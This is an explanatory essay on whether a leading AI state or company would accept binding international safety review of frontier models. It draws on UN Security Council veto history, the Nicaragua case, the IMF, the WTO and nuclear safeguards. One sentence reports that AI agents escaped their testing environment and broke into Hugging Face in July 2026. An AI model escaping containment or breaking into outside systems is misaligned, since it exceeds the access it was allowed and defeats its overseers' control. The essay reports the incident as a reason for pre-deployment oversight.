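# Whether a dominant AI developer or state would accept binding multilateral safety review

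## What binding international safety review would require, and of whom

Binding international safety review is a proposal for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Outside evaluators would test such a model under rules agreed on by several states, and the developer would have to act on their findings, even if that meant keeping the model off the market. No worldwide body has this power today.

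The main obstacle to binding review is getting the leading state or company to consent. A handful of American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. A review would have to include these developers to cover the models that people worry about most, and it would need the power to overrule them. Governments have faced versions of this problem since 1946, when the United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, offered on certain conditions to put atomic energy under international control.

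### The Call of September 2026

The AI version of the question took its present shape on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched a joint statement as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short, and its three demands go to three different audiences:

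1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
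3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement), and convene states when a model's capabilities pass a threshold.

Some press coverage made the Call sound stronger than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures", but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call. "Mandatory" appears once, in the demand on companies, which is odd because a company can promise to test its models, but only a legislature or a treaty can make testing a legal duty. The signatories name neither. The institution in the third demand would convene states once a model passed a threshold, but the text gives it no power to stop a release.

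The Call also creates no UN agency, technical thresholds or mandatory global testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out. It doesn't specify who picks the evaluators, how much access is "sufficient", or what happens to a model that fails. Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps them under control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). But the Call itself does not include an explicit request for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted.

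Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The list on the Finnish president's page has 22 names at launch, from 20 states and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that nine more countries joined later. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. The most concrete idea from that meeting was a modest one from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation.

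The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc observed that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at launch. Most signatories lead middle powers, which have diplomatic, market or supply-chain weight but do not develop the leading models, so the review they were asking for would fall mainly on others.

### What makes a review binding and multilateral

A review is an outside assessment of a model or the precautions around it. It is *binding* when the reviewed party has a legal duty to act on the findings. It is *multilateral* when it runs under rules that several states have agreed on, rather than those of one government or company. Several arrangements from 2026 meet only part of this definition but can easily be mistaken for binding multilateral review.

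The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is multilateral, but it gives expert advice rather than binding review. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the UN's timeline of its work on AI. The panel's members may well be right, but no developer has to act on their warning.

Voluntary testing comes closer to binding review, at least in its wording. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration sponsored by France (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" and to independent third-party evaluation. However, "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards, so an American company would answer to whatever Washington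 had adopted. The declaration also has no legal force. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, did not object to its contents but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

Unlike the Paris text, national controls are binding. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took them offline on 12 June to comply, although it said that the government's security concern did not warrant the step. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the directive "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). A national licensing system, where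 a developer needs its own government's permission before release, would likewise bind the company and leave control with one state. A leading state that is willing to overrule its own companies can still refuse to be bound by anyone else's decisions.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to start discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He wanted the framework within a year and suggested that countries first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also asked for independent and credible oversight. But the summit sought principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system,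 rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the follow-up falls to his successor.

### One model's passage through a review

Suppose there were a treaty on binding safety review, with forty member states and a new agency to run the tests. Suppose also that an American company finished training a model in March and wanted to release it in June.

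The treaty cannot reach the company directly, because treaties create duties for states. The United States must have joined, and Congress must have passed a law that turns the agency's findings into duties for companies on American soil. So the first chance to stop the review comes before the model exists. The government can decline to join, or it can join and never pass the law. (A company that wants the same result can lobby for either, or move its work to a country outside the treaty.)

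Next, the model has to cross the threshold that triggers a review. If the threshold is, for example, the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, the developer measures it first, since it alone has the model. It can test lightly, report late, or argue that the result falls just short. A threshold on the computing power used in training is easier to check from outside, but it is a cruder guide to danger. The government can try to avoid review earlier, during treaty negotiations, by holding out for a threshold above anything its companies are about to build or for a clause that exempts military models.

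The Call asks for testing before deployment, but a review that starts when a company is ready to sell its model can miss harm that happens during development, even if everyone behaves well. One of the incidents behind the Call was of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment and broke into the AI software repository Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times.

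In April the agency's evaluators arrive. They could be given access to the finished model as any customer uses it, a version with its safeguards switched off, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior), or the company's records of how the model behaved in training. A reassuring result is less informative when evaluators have less access, but a company that offers the minimum the treaty allows has still formally complied. The government can also keep the team out by invoking national security. The June directive shows how easily this could happen, because an order that stops foreign nationals from using a model also stops foreign evaluators unless it includes an exception for them.

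In May the team concludes that the model can break into defended networks and that its safeguards fail. If the agency's report is final, that settles the matter. If a council of member states has to adopt the report, the United States can gather votes against it, or block it alone if it has a veto (the formal right of one member to stop a decision the others support).

The company must now hold the model back until it has fixed the fault and passed a second test. It could release the model anyway, or supply it to a few large customers and call this a trial, and the government could choose not to intervene. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related treaty that caps the computing power used in training, and pessimistically assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI development. In that case, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging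 its reputation.

The last resort is to leave the treaty. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that they mainly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may withdraw, and that none has specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

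### Five forms of blocking

Blocking is any act that stops review from applying to oneself. The stopping points in the example fall into five groups.

- **Staying out.** The state never joins, or never passes the law that would bind its companies. The American and Chinese absence from the Call looks like this, but it is weak evidence. The Call contains no duties to escape, and a government might skip a declaration and still negotiate a treaty, or sign the declaration and reject the treaty.
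- **Vetoing inside.** The state joins and uses its formal rights to stop a decision, whether on a threshold or on a finding about a particular model.
- **Winning an exemption.** A clause or a settled practice frees a named party, or a class of its activities, from a rule that binds the rest. A carve-out for military models is the obvious case. A threshold that one country's models never reach has the same effect and is much harder to spot.
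- **Withholding compliance.** The rule applies and the reviewed party does not carry it out. Late reports, thin access and unenforced findings all belong here.
- **Leaving.** The state withdraws, usually after a notice period.

When a state stays out of the review or leaves it, everyone knows, and the others can decide whether to go on without it. An exemption or quiet non-compliance can leave the review running, with inspectors, reports and an annual budget, while the one actor it was meant for goes unreviewed. A signature is therefore weak evidence of acceptance. Much better evidence would be the leader withholding one of its own models after the review found against it.

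### Who is in the lead, and by how much

A dominant actor is the state or company whose AI capability is ahead of all others by a margin that matters. The margin is commonly measured by how many months a rival takes to match the leader's existing model. Finke assumes that American models are around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, a figure taken from work by Emberson earlier in 2026 and used as a working assumption about how existing trends will continue. Any such estimate depends on the choice of tests and can miss models that a developer hasn't released, so it supports little more than the claim that the lead is months rather than years.

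Even so, the rough size of the lead matters a good deal. In the example, suppose the agency holds the American model from June until the following January, while a Chinese developer outside the treaty carries on as before. The American company would lose its seven-month lead on the market. This is close to the worst case, since the company would be training its next model in the meantime, and a two-month review would use up far less of the lead. But it explains why Finke expects the incentives of signatories to depend sensitively on the gap between the first state and the second. The size of the lead also affects how much a promise to stay in the treaty is worth. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty on computing power. If a review treaty had the same term, a state with a seven-month lead could give notice on the day of an unwelcome finding, wait out the four months,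 and release the model while still ahead.

The Associated Press, reporting on the G7 summit in June, described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as three of the most powerful AI companies. They are close enough together that "dominant" describes the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers, better than it describes any single company. A company leading such a close field has its lead threatened more by domestic competitors than by a foreign rival that avoids review, and it could lose first place within weeks if a delay applied to it alone.

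A lead of some months in AI is not a monopoly. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, so it could offer to give up something its rivals lacked. A country some months ahead in AI can offer to give up only its lead time. If it holds back a dangerous model on its own, a model with the same abilities is likely to appear elsewhere before long. The leader therefore has a reason to want a review that also binds its nearest rival, and an equally good reason to refuse one that does not.

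## The case that a dominant power blocks review or exempts itself

On one view, the leading AI state would treat a binding review body as strong states have treated many other international bodies. It would help set up the body, support its authority over everyone else, and keep a way to block decisions against itself. If the other states refused to allow this, it would stay out.

The argument starts from bargaining power. A state that leads a field gains when rules bind its rivals but loses when they bind it too. Other states need the leader to join a review body, but the leader can usually manage without one, so it can demand favorable terms when the members write the rules. Those terms are hard to renegotiate later because the leader's privileges tend to cover amendments too. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer made the general version of this argument in the mid-1990s, writing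 that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among their members.

On this view, the United States and China might each accept an agency that tests everyone's AI models if each could block findings against its own models. The view would look wrong if leading states had often joined bodies that could overrule them on important matters, kept no way to block those bodies' decisions, and complied anyway. The UN Security Council provides the longest record for checking this, because five states have held a veto there since 1946.

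### How a veto stops a decision

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Unlike the Assembly, the Council can impose legal duties on every UN member.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each Security Council member has one vote, and procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can defeat a draft that the other fourteen support.

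On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a United States proposal to renew for a year the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The proposal would have passed if the two votes against had come from elected members.

Because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, permanent members can't use it to keep a subject off the agenda, to stop the Council from inviting an outsider to speak, or to prevent it from passing a deadlocked matter to the General Assembly. In 1945 they claimed the right to veto the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural. A permanent member could then vote no once to classify the matter as substantive and again to defeat it. Nobody has used this "double veto" since 1959.

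The Council lets a draft pass when a permanent member abstains or is absent, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, the other members authorised military help for South Korea. A permanent member can also abstain to let through a text it dislikes. In October 2025 Russia complained about an American draft on Western Sahara but abstained, and the draft passed with eleven votes. Russia's envoy said he wanted to give the peace process another chance, according to EFE's *Rusia no vetó resolución sobre Sáhara*.

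Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on it, which is close to a ban on judging one's own case. But this rule applies only to the peaceful settlement of disputes, where the Council makes recommendations, and not to sanctions or the use of force.

Even this narrow ban fell into disuse. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and cites a scholar who found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member said in its explanation of vote that Russia should have abstained. The study suggests that the other four permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. An AI treaty could bar a state from voting on its own companies' models, but the states most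 likely to face review would all have the same reason to let the rule lapse.

### Why the founders granted it

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the UN Security Council veto at Yalta in February 1945. They were reacting to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where any member of its Council could block action. Giving that power to only five states looked like an improvement. The League had also struggled without the United States, which never joined, and the founders wanted the great powers to have a stake in the new organisation.

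The permanent members also wanted the veto because enforcing a Security Council decision could mean sending their own troops, and they did not intend to let other countries vote them into a war. With a veto, each could stop the others from turning the UN against it.

Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states and would freeze the power relations of 1945. They lost. Tom Connally, an American senator at the San Francisco conference, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report: "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. President Harry Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate, which is relevant to AI because a review treaty would probably need the Senate's consent too. (The great powers were arguing over vetoes again in 1946, this time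 over atomic energy.)

### The record up to late 2026

Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a guide to the UN Security Council's procedure, count 320 vetoes as of 7 April 2026 in their *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The total includes the year's first veto, which China and Russia cast together that day. They blocked a text proposed by Bahrain that demanded that Iran stop attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz and encouraged states to coordinate naval escorts, as reported in Dnews' *Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας ΟΗΕ*.

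China and Russia vetoed the Iran panel in September. On 30 October Russia alone vetoed an American draft that would have supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. The totals below add these votes to the April count.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Vetoes to 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 156 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 94 |
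| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 |
| China | 22 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 320 | 323 |

Some veto counts are higher than others because sources define a veto differently. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) generally counts a permanent member's "no" vote as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have had enough votes to pass. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* reported an American veto in March 2026, but the draft had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway.

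The same thing happened in October, when Russia put forward its own Western Sahara text. *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, reported that the United States vetoed it and eleven members voted against it. AP's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reported three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. On either account, the draft fell well short of nine votes in favour, so the US vote against it was not a veto under the British rule.

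The totals don't show whom the vetoes protected. Sixty of the 320 vetoes in the April count blocked countries from joining the UN, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of those. These membership vetoes had more to do with the balance of votes in the General Assembly than with scrutiny of the vetoing state. About half of American vetoes have shielded Israel. Since 2011, Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, including one in 2014 that would have referred the situation there to the International Criminal Court.

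The permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoed 24 draft resolutions and amendments from February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to October 2026.

| Whom the veto mainly protected | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The vetoing state | 4 | Russia on Ukraine |
| An ally or partner | 15 | The United States on Israel (8); Russia, alone or with China, on Syria (2), North Korea (2), Iran (2) and Mali (1) |
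| Another interest | 5 | Russia and China on American drafts about Gaza (2); Russia on Sudan, weapons in space and Western Sahara |

Some of these placements are debatable. The panels on North Korea and Iran might have reported on Russia itself, which Britain's ambassador accused of receiving North Korean missiles and Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. Counting those two vetoes as self-protection raises the first row to six and lowers the second to thirteen. Under either count, most of the recent vetoes protected someone other than the state that cast them.

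Permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto when their own conduct was at issue. The Soviet Union did so over Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980. Britain and France did so over Suez, and the United States over its invasions of Grenada and Panama. China has no case on that scale, although it vetoed UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia in the 1990s because those countries had ties with Taiwan.

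Permanent members may have cast few vetoes to protect themselves because they rarely need to, or because other states, expecting a veto, rarely draft resolutions against them.

### Drafts that never reach a vote

Diplomats call the threat of a veto a "pocket veto". The state that threatens one may never have to vote, because the sponsors drop or weaken the draft first. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where open or implied threats prevented meaningful action after the Cold War. It also explains that nobody has a reliable count of these threats because members normally circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass, and an implied threat may leave no written record.

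The same problem would affect AI review. Suppose an agency's council had never rejected an American model. Its members might have found every model safe, or they might have softened their findings because they expected Washington to block anything harsher. An outsider could not tell which from the votes alone.

The threat of a veto does not always stop the action that a draft resolution was meant to authorise. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a second resolution on Iraq after France said it would vote no, and the invasion went ahead without one. NATO had also gone to war over Kosovo in 1999 without a Security Council vote, partly because it expected a Russian veto. The strongest states have therefore been able to avoid being overruled both by vetoing decisions against themselves and by acting without authorisation when another state would veto it.

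### Nicaragua and the World Court

The clearest case of a state blocking action on a review of its own conduct is that of the United States in 1986. Nicaragua had sued it at the International Court of Justice for arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

The United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, with reservations. One of them, the Connally reservation, excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States", which let Washington decide what the court could hear. The United States did not rely on this reservation in the case Nicaragua filed in April 1984. Three days before the filing, it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The court held that the United States had promised six months' notice of any termination, and took the case. The United States withdrew from the proceedings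 in January 1985 and later that year gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law in its actions against Nicaragua, and that it must stop them and pay reparations. Nicaragua turned to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, which lets a state ask the Council to act when its opponent ignores a judgment. On 31 July eleven members voted for a draft resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The United States vetoed another draft on 28 October. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but the United States never paid, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

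The court ruled against the United States, which then used its veto to stop the Security Council from backing the ruling. The judgment still stood, and lawyers still cite it. The draft resolutions did not threaten sanctions, so the United States might have ignored them even if they had passed. The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain was little help to Nicaragua, because it applies only to decisions under the provisions named in Article 27 of the UN Charter, and Article 94 is not among them.

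### Blocking without a Security Council seat

A state can have the power to block decisions even if the rules don't formally grant it a veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, members' votes depend largely on the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as changing members' shares or amending the Fund's founding agreement, need 85 percent, so the other members cannot pass them without US support.

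The need for American approval held up one reform for years. In 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to move voting shares towards China and other emerging economies. The Obama administration supported the change, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. A government can therefore want an agreement and still be unable to deliver it. In 1978, as the American voting share was falling towards 20 percent, members had raised the Fund's threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto.

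The IMF also reviews the American economy regularly, as it does those of other members, and the United States takes part. The United States can ignore the staff's recommendations, which are only advice. Binding review involves both an outside assessment and a duty to act on it, and Washington has found the assessment much easier to accept.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) fits this view less well, because there the leading power accepted rulings that it could not veto. Before 1995, any country could block a trade ruling, including the country that had lost. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, which is unlikely because the winner would have to agree too. The United States had pushed for stronger enforcement, partly because it brought many complaints itself. It then lost a good number of cases and changed its laws or policies in response to many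 of them, even though it was more dominant in those years than at any other time since 1945.

The United States could still obstruct review by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which required consensus. The body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal from a losing state. The Obama administration blocked a South Korean member's second term in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. American officials argued that the members had exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and treated past rulings as binding precedent, and some other governments partly agreed. By December 2019 only one member remained, so the body could no longer hear new appeals.

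A state that loses a WTO dispute at the first stage can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and this leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this in January 2023, after WTO panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and some other members set up a substitute appeal system, but the United States did not join.

The WTO case weakens the claim that a dominant state will never accept binding review. But it suggests that acceptance can last only as long as the state finds the results tolerable, and that a review body is vulnerable wherever it needs that state's consent to keep operating. An AI agency could need that consent to appoint evaluators, pass its annual budget, or get visas for inspectors.

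The nuclear powers have relied on exemptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, though all five have made voluntary agreements with the agency.

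The American agreement, in force since 1980, covers civilian facilities but excludes activities that the United States decides have "direct national security significance". The government gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, from which inspectors choose a few, and it can remove a facility from the list. President Lyndon Johnson first made the offer in 1967 in response to countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The offer let the United States accept some of the inconvenience of inspections without exposing its weapons programme.

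An exemption for military models in an AI treaty would work in much the same way, but the line would be harder to draw than the one between a civilian reactor and a warhead factory, which are separate facilities. An army and a bank might use the same model. If a government could exempt any model its armed forces used, it could probably exempt every leading model its companies made.

### How far the record supports the prediction

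Vetoes are a biased sample of the Security Council's work, because they happen when members disagree and one of them forces a vote. Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026) lists 2,815 resolutions adopted by 30 January 2026, whereas vetoes had blocked about 265 proposals. On these rough figures, permanent members stopped about one in twelve proposals that could otherwise have passed. Global Policy Forum's *Changing Patterns in the Use of the Veto in the Security Council*, which uses older data, found that only a minority of vetoes concerned vital questions of international security.

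But the one-in-twelve figure is not much use for predicting how a state would respond to a review of itself. Most resolutions concern countries that have no veto, and the pocket veto keeps many of the hard cases from reaching a vote. A better comparison would include only decisions that imposed a real burden on a permanent member against its wishes, but there are hardly any because the rules let each of the five block them.

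The permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted binding rules that apply to every state. The best example is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. It requires states not to help terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such activity, and to control related materials. States must report their progress to a committee of Council members. The United States promoted the resolution and is also bound by it.

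Dominant powers don't exempt themselves from everything, but complying with Resolution 1540 took little change on their part. They already had most of the laws it required, they shared an interest in keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and it didn't limit their own arsenals. The resolution's committee decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to criticize a permanent member. A similar AI rule might require every state to stop criminals from stealing model weights. Washington and Beijing could accept such a rule much more easily than an agency that could stop them from releasing a model.

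The veto record is also weaker evidence about dominance than it first appears. Russia has cast the most vetoes since 1990, though it was never the world's strongest state in that period. Britain and France have cast none since December 1989. The United States cast its first veto only in March 1970, because until then it could count on a friendly majority. The 1990s, when American power faced the least resistance, had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten.

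This pattern suggests that states use the veto when they are losing votes, and a dominant state may rarely lose them. An American government that could count on most members of an AI agency's council would not need a formal veto, so the absence of American vetoes would not show that it had accepted review.

### Whether the great powers would leave without it

Defenders of the veto argue that the great powers would not take part without it. They say that if the Council could order sanctions against the United States or China, the target would ignore the order or leave, and trying to enforce it could start a war. Russia also argues that the veto pushes members to compromise, and there is some support for this. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries into Syria, and the Council agreed on a renewal soon afterwards.

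The history fits this defence of the veto fairly well. The United States never joined the League, and Japan and Germany left it in 1933, but none of the five permanent members has left the UN. The United States has left UN agencies where it has no veto, including UNESCO (the educational and cultural agency) in 1984 and the World Health Organization in January 2026. These examples don't prove that the veto kept anyone in, since the United States has stayed for decades in other bodies that could outvote it, and the League's members left even though they had a veto. But a state would give up much more by leaving the Security Council than by leaving one of these agencies.

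The defence explains why great powers join better than it supports expecting them to comply. The veto helped keep the United States in the UN, but it also let the United States stop the Security Council from backing the Nicaragua judgment. A leader with a veto over an AI agency might usefully share incident reports, lend its experts and accept tests of other countries' models, but the agency still couldn't hold back the leader's own model unless the leader agreed.

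### Attempts to get round the veto

States that dislike the veto cannot abolish it on their own, because amending the UN Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report counts 107 supporters, but France is the only permanent member among them.

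The General Assembly has tried two remedies of its own. It passed the older one, the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, in 1950 to break the deadlock over Korea. When a veto stops the Council from acting, any nine of its members can refer the matter to the Assembly, because the referral is a procedural vote and can't be vetoed. The Assembly can also call an emergency session by majority vote. It can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority but cannot make them binding.

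The General Assembly's best result after a veto came in 1956, when Britain and France vetoed Security Council drafts on the Suez crisis and the Assembly took over. Both countries withdrew from Egypt and a UN force went in, but they were also under heavy pressure from the United States, which opposed the operation. After Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly deplored the invasion and later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but Russia did not withdraw. Assembly votes seem to work better on a permanent member when a stronger state is pushing in the same direction, and a dominant AI power would by definition face no stronger state.

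Under the newer remedy, which dates from April 2022, the Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The vetoing state gets priority on the list of speakers. It does not have to explain its veto, but every state that cast one up to the end of 2025 chose to speak. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly held such a debate on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026.

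The debates make vetoes more public, but there is no sign that they have made them rarer. Permanent members vetoed 20 proposals in the seven years from 2015 to 2021, and 23 in the four and a half years after the rule took effect. Many of the later vetoes concerned the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so the comparison can't show how many there would have been without the debates. Publicity did not deter the United States from vetoing a draft in September 2025 that demanded a ceasefire in Gaza and had the support of all fourteen other members, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'*.

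Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make the veto support enforcement. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025.

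Russia and China replied that the move was legally invalid and that the sanctions had ended for good that October. In April 2026 they rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat had proposed for the monitoring panel, according to diplomats cited by The National. By mid-September the members had still not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, which could not work without one. The panel's mandate then came up for renewal, and an ordinary veto was enough to block it. Britain's ambassador insisted afterwards that the sanctions still bound every UN member, but there was no longer a UN panel to check who was breaking them.

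## The case that a leading power accepts limits when they serve it

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. World War II had exhausted its allies and enemies, so it could have imposed much of what it wanted without joining anything. These arrangements gave it a great deal of influence but also put some limits on what it could do.

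On a second view of dominant powers, the United States gave up some freedom of action in exchange for other states' cooperation. Such cooperation lasts longer and takes fewer resources to maintain than cooperation a leading state obtains by force. An AI leader might accept review for the same reason, provided the review gave it something it couldn't get alone.

### What the leader buys with restraint

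The best-known version of this view is *After Victory* (2001), by the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry. The book begins with the end of a major war, when the winner holds a "windfall" of power and has to decide how to use it. The winner can dominate other states by using its strength to win each dispute, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept.

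The last option is hard because the weaker states fear the other two. They have little reason to tie themselves to a country that may later exploit or desert them. Ikenberry's answer is *strategic restraint*, in which the strong state limits its own power through institutions in return for the others' cooperation.

The leader gains from accepting limits because its advantage will probably shrink as other countries recover. It starts out "sitting on a declining power base", a phrase of Ikenberry's that one of his critics quotes in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002). Rules it writes at the peak of its strength can still benefit it after it has lost that strength.

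A leading state's promise of restraint is hard to believe on its own, because the state is strong enough to break it. An institution makes the promise more believable by giving weaker states votes, procedures and regular meetings, which keep the leader from breaking its word quickly or quietly. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which limits the "returns to power". A party that wins an election can't use its term to abolish the next one, so its opponents can accept losing.

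He traces the practice through three settlements. After the Napoleonic wars, Britain and the other victors tied potential rivals together in an alliance rather than relying only on a balance of power. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson wanted much more ambitious commitments, but the United States then stayed out of the League. After 1945 the United States built more institutions than any leading power before it.

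Ikenberry explains the differences with two variables, the gap in power and the type of government. A leader that is far ahead can give up short-term gains for long-term ones, and weaker states have more reason to want protection from it. He also argues that democracies are better able to make binding commitments to one another.

A large lead may not make an AI leader more willing to accept review, although the first variable implies that it makes restraint easier. In 1945 the United States could expect others to catch up. An AI leader might expect its lead to grow if its models speed up its own research. It would then have no declining position to protect, and it could get better terms by waiting.

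The second variable is discouraging, because China is the rival that matters most to the United States and is not a democracy. Glaser (2019) made a related criticism of the broader idea of a liberal international order, which he thought focused on relations among members and neglected relations with other states. Ikenberry does have one case involving a state outside the order. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. But the Soviet Union was also in deep trouble by then and had few ways to resist.

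Even if Ikenberry is right, his theory doesn't predict that a leader will accept binding review. He acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other states into the postwar institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". An AI agency with an American veto would fit both his account and the view that dominant powers exempt themselves. The two views differ on whether the remaining limits have any real effect on the leader.

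### Whether institutions hold the strongest member

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised the book he was reviewing but doubted that institutions bind strong states. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". The strongest state can use an institution it controls to bind others, but an institution independent of that state cannot make it obey.

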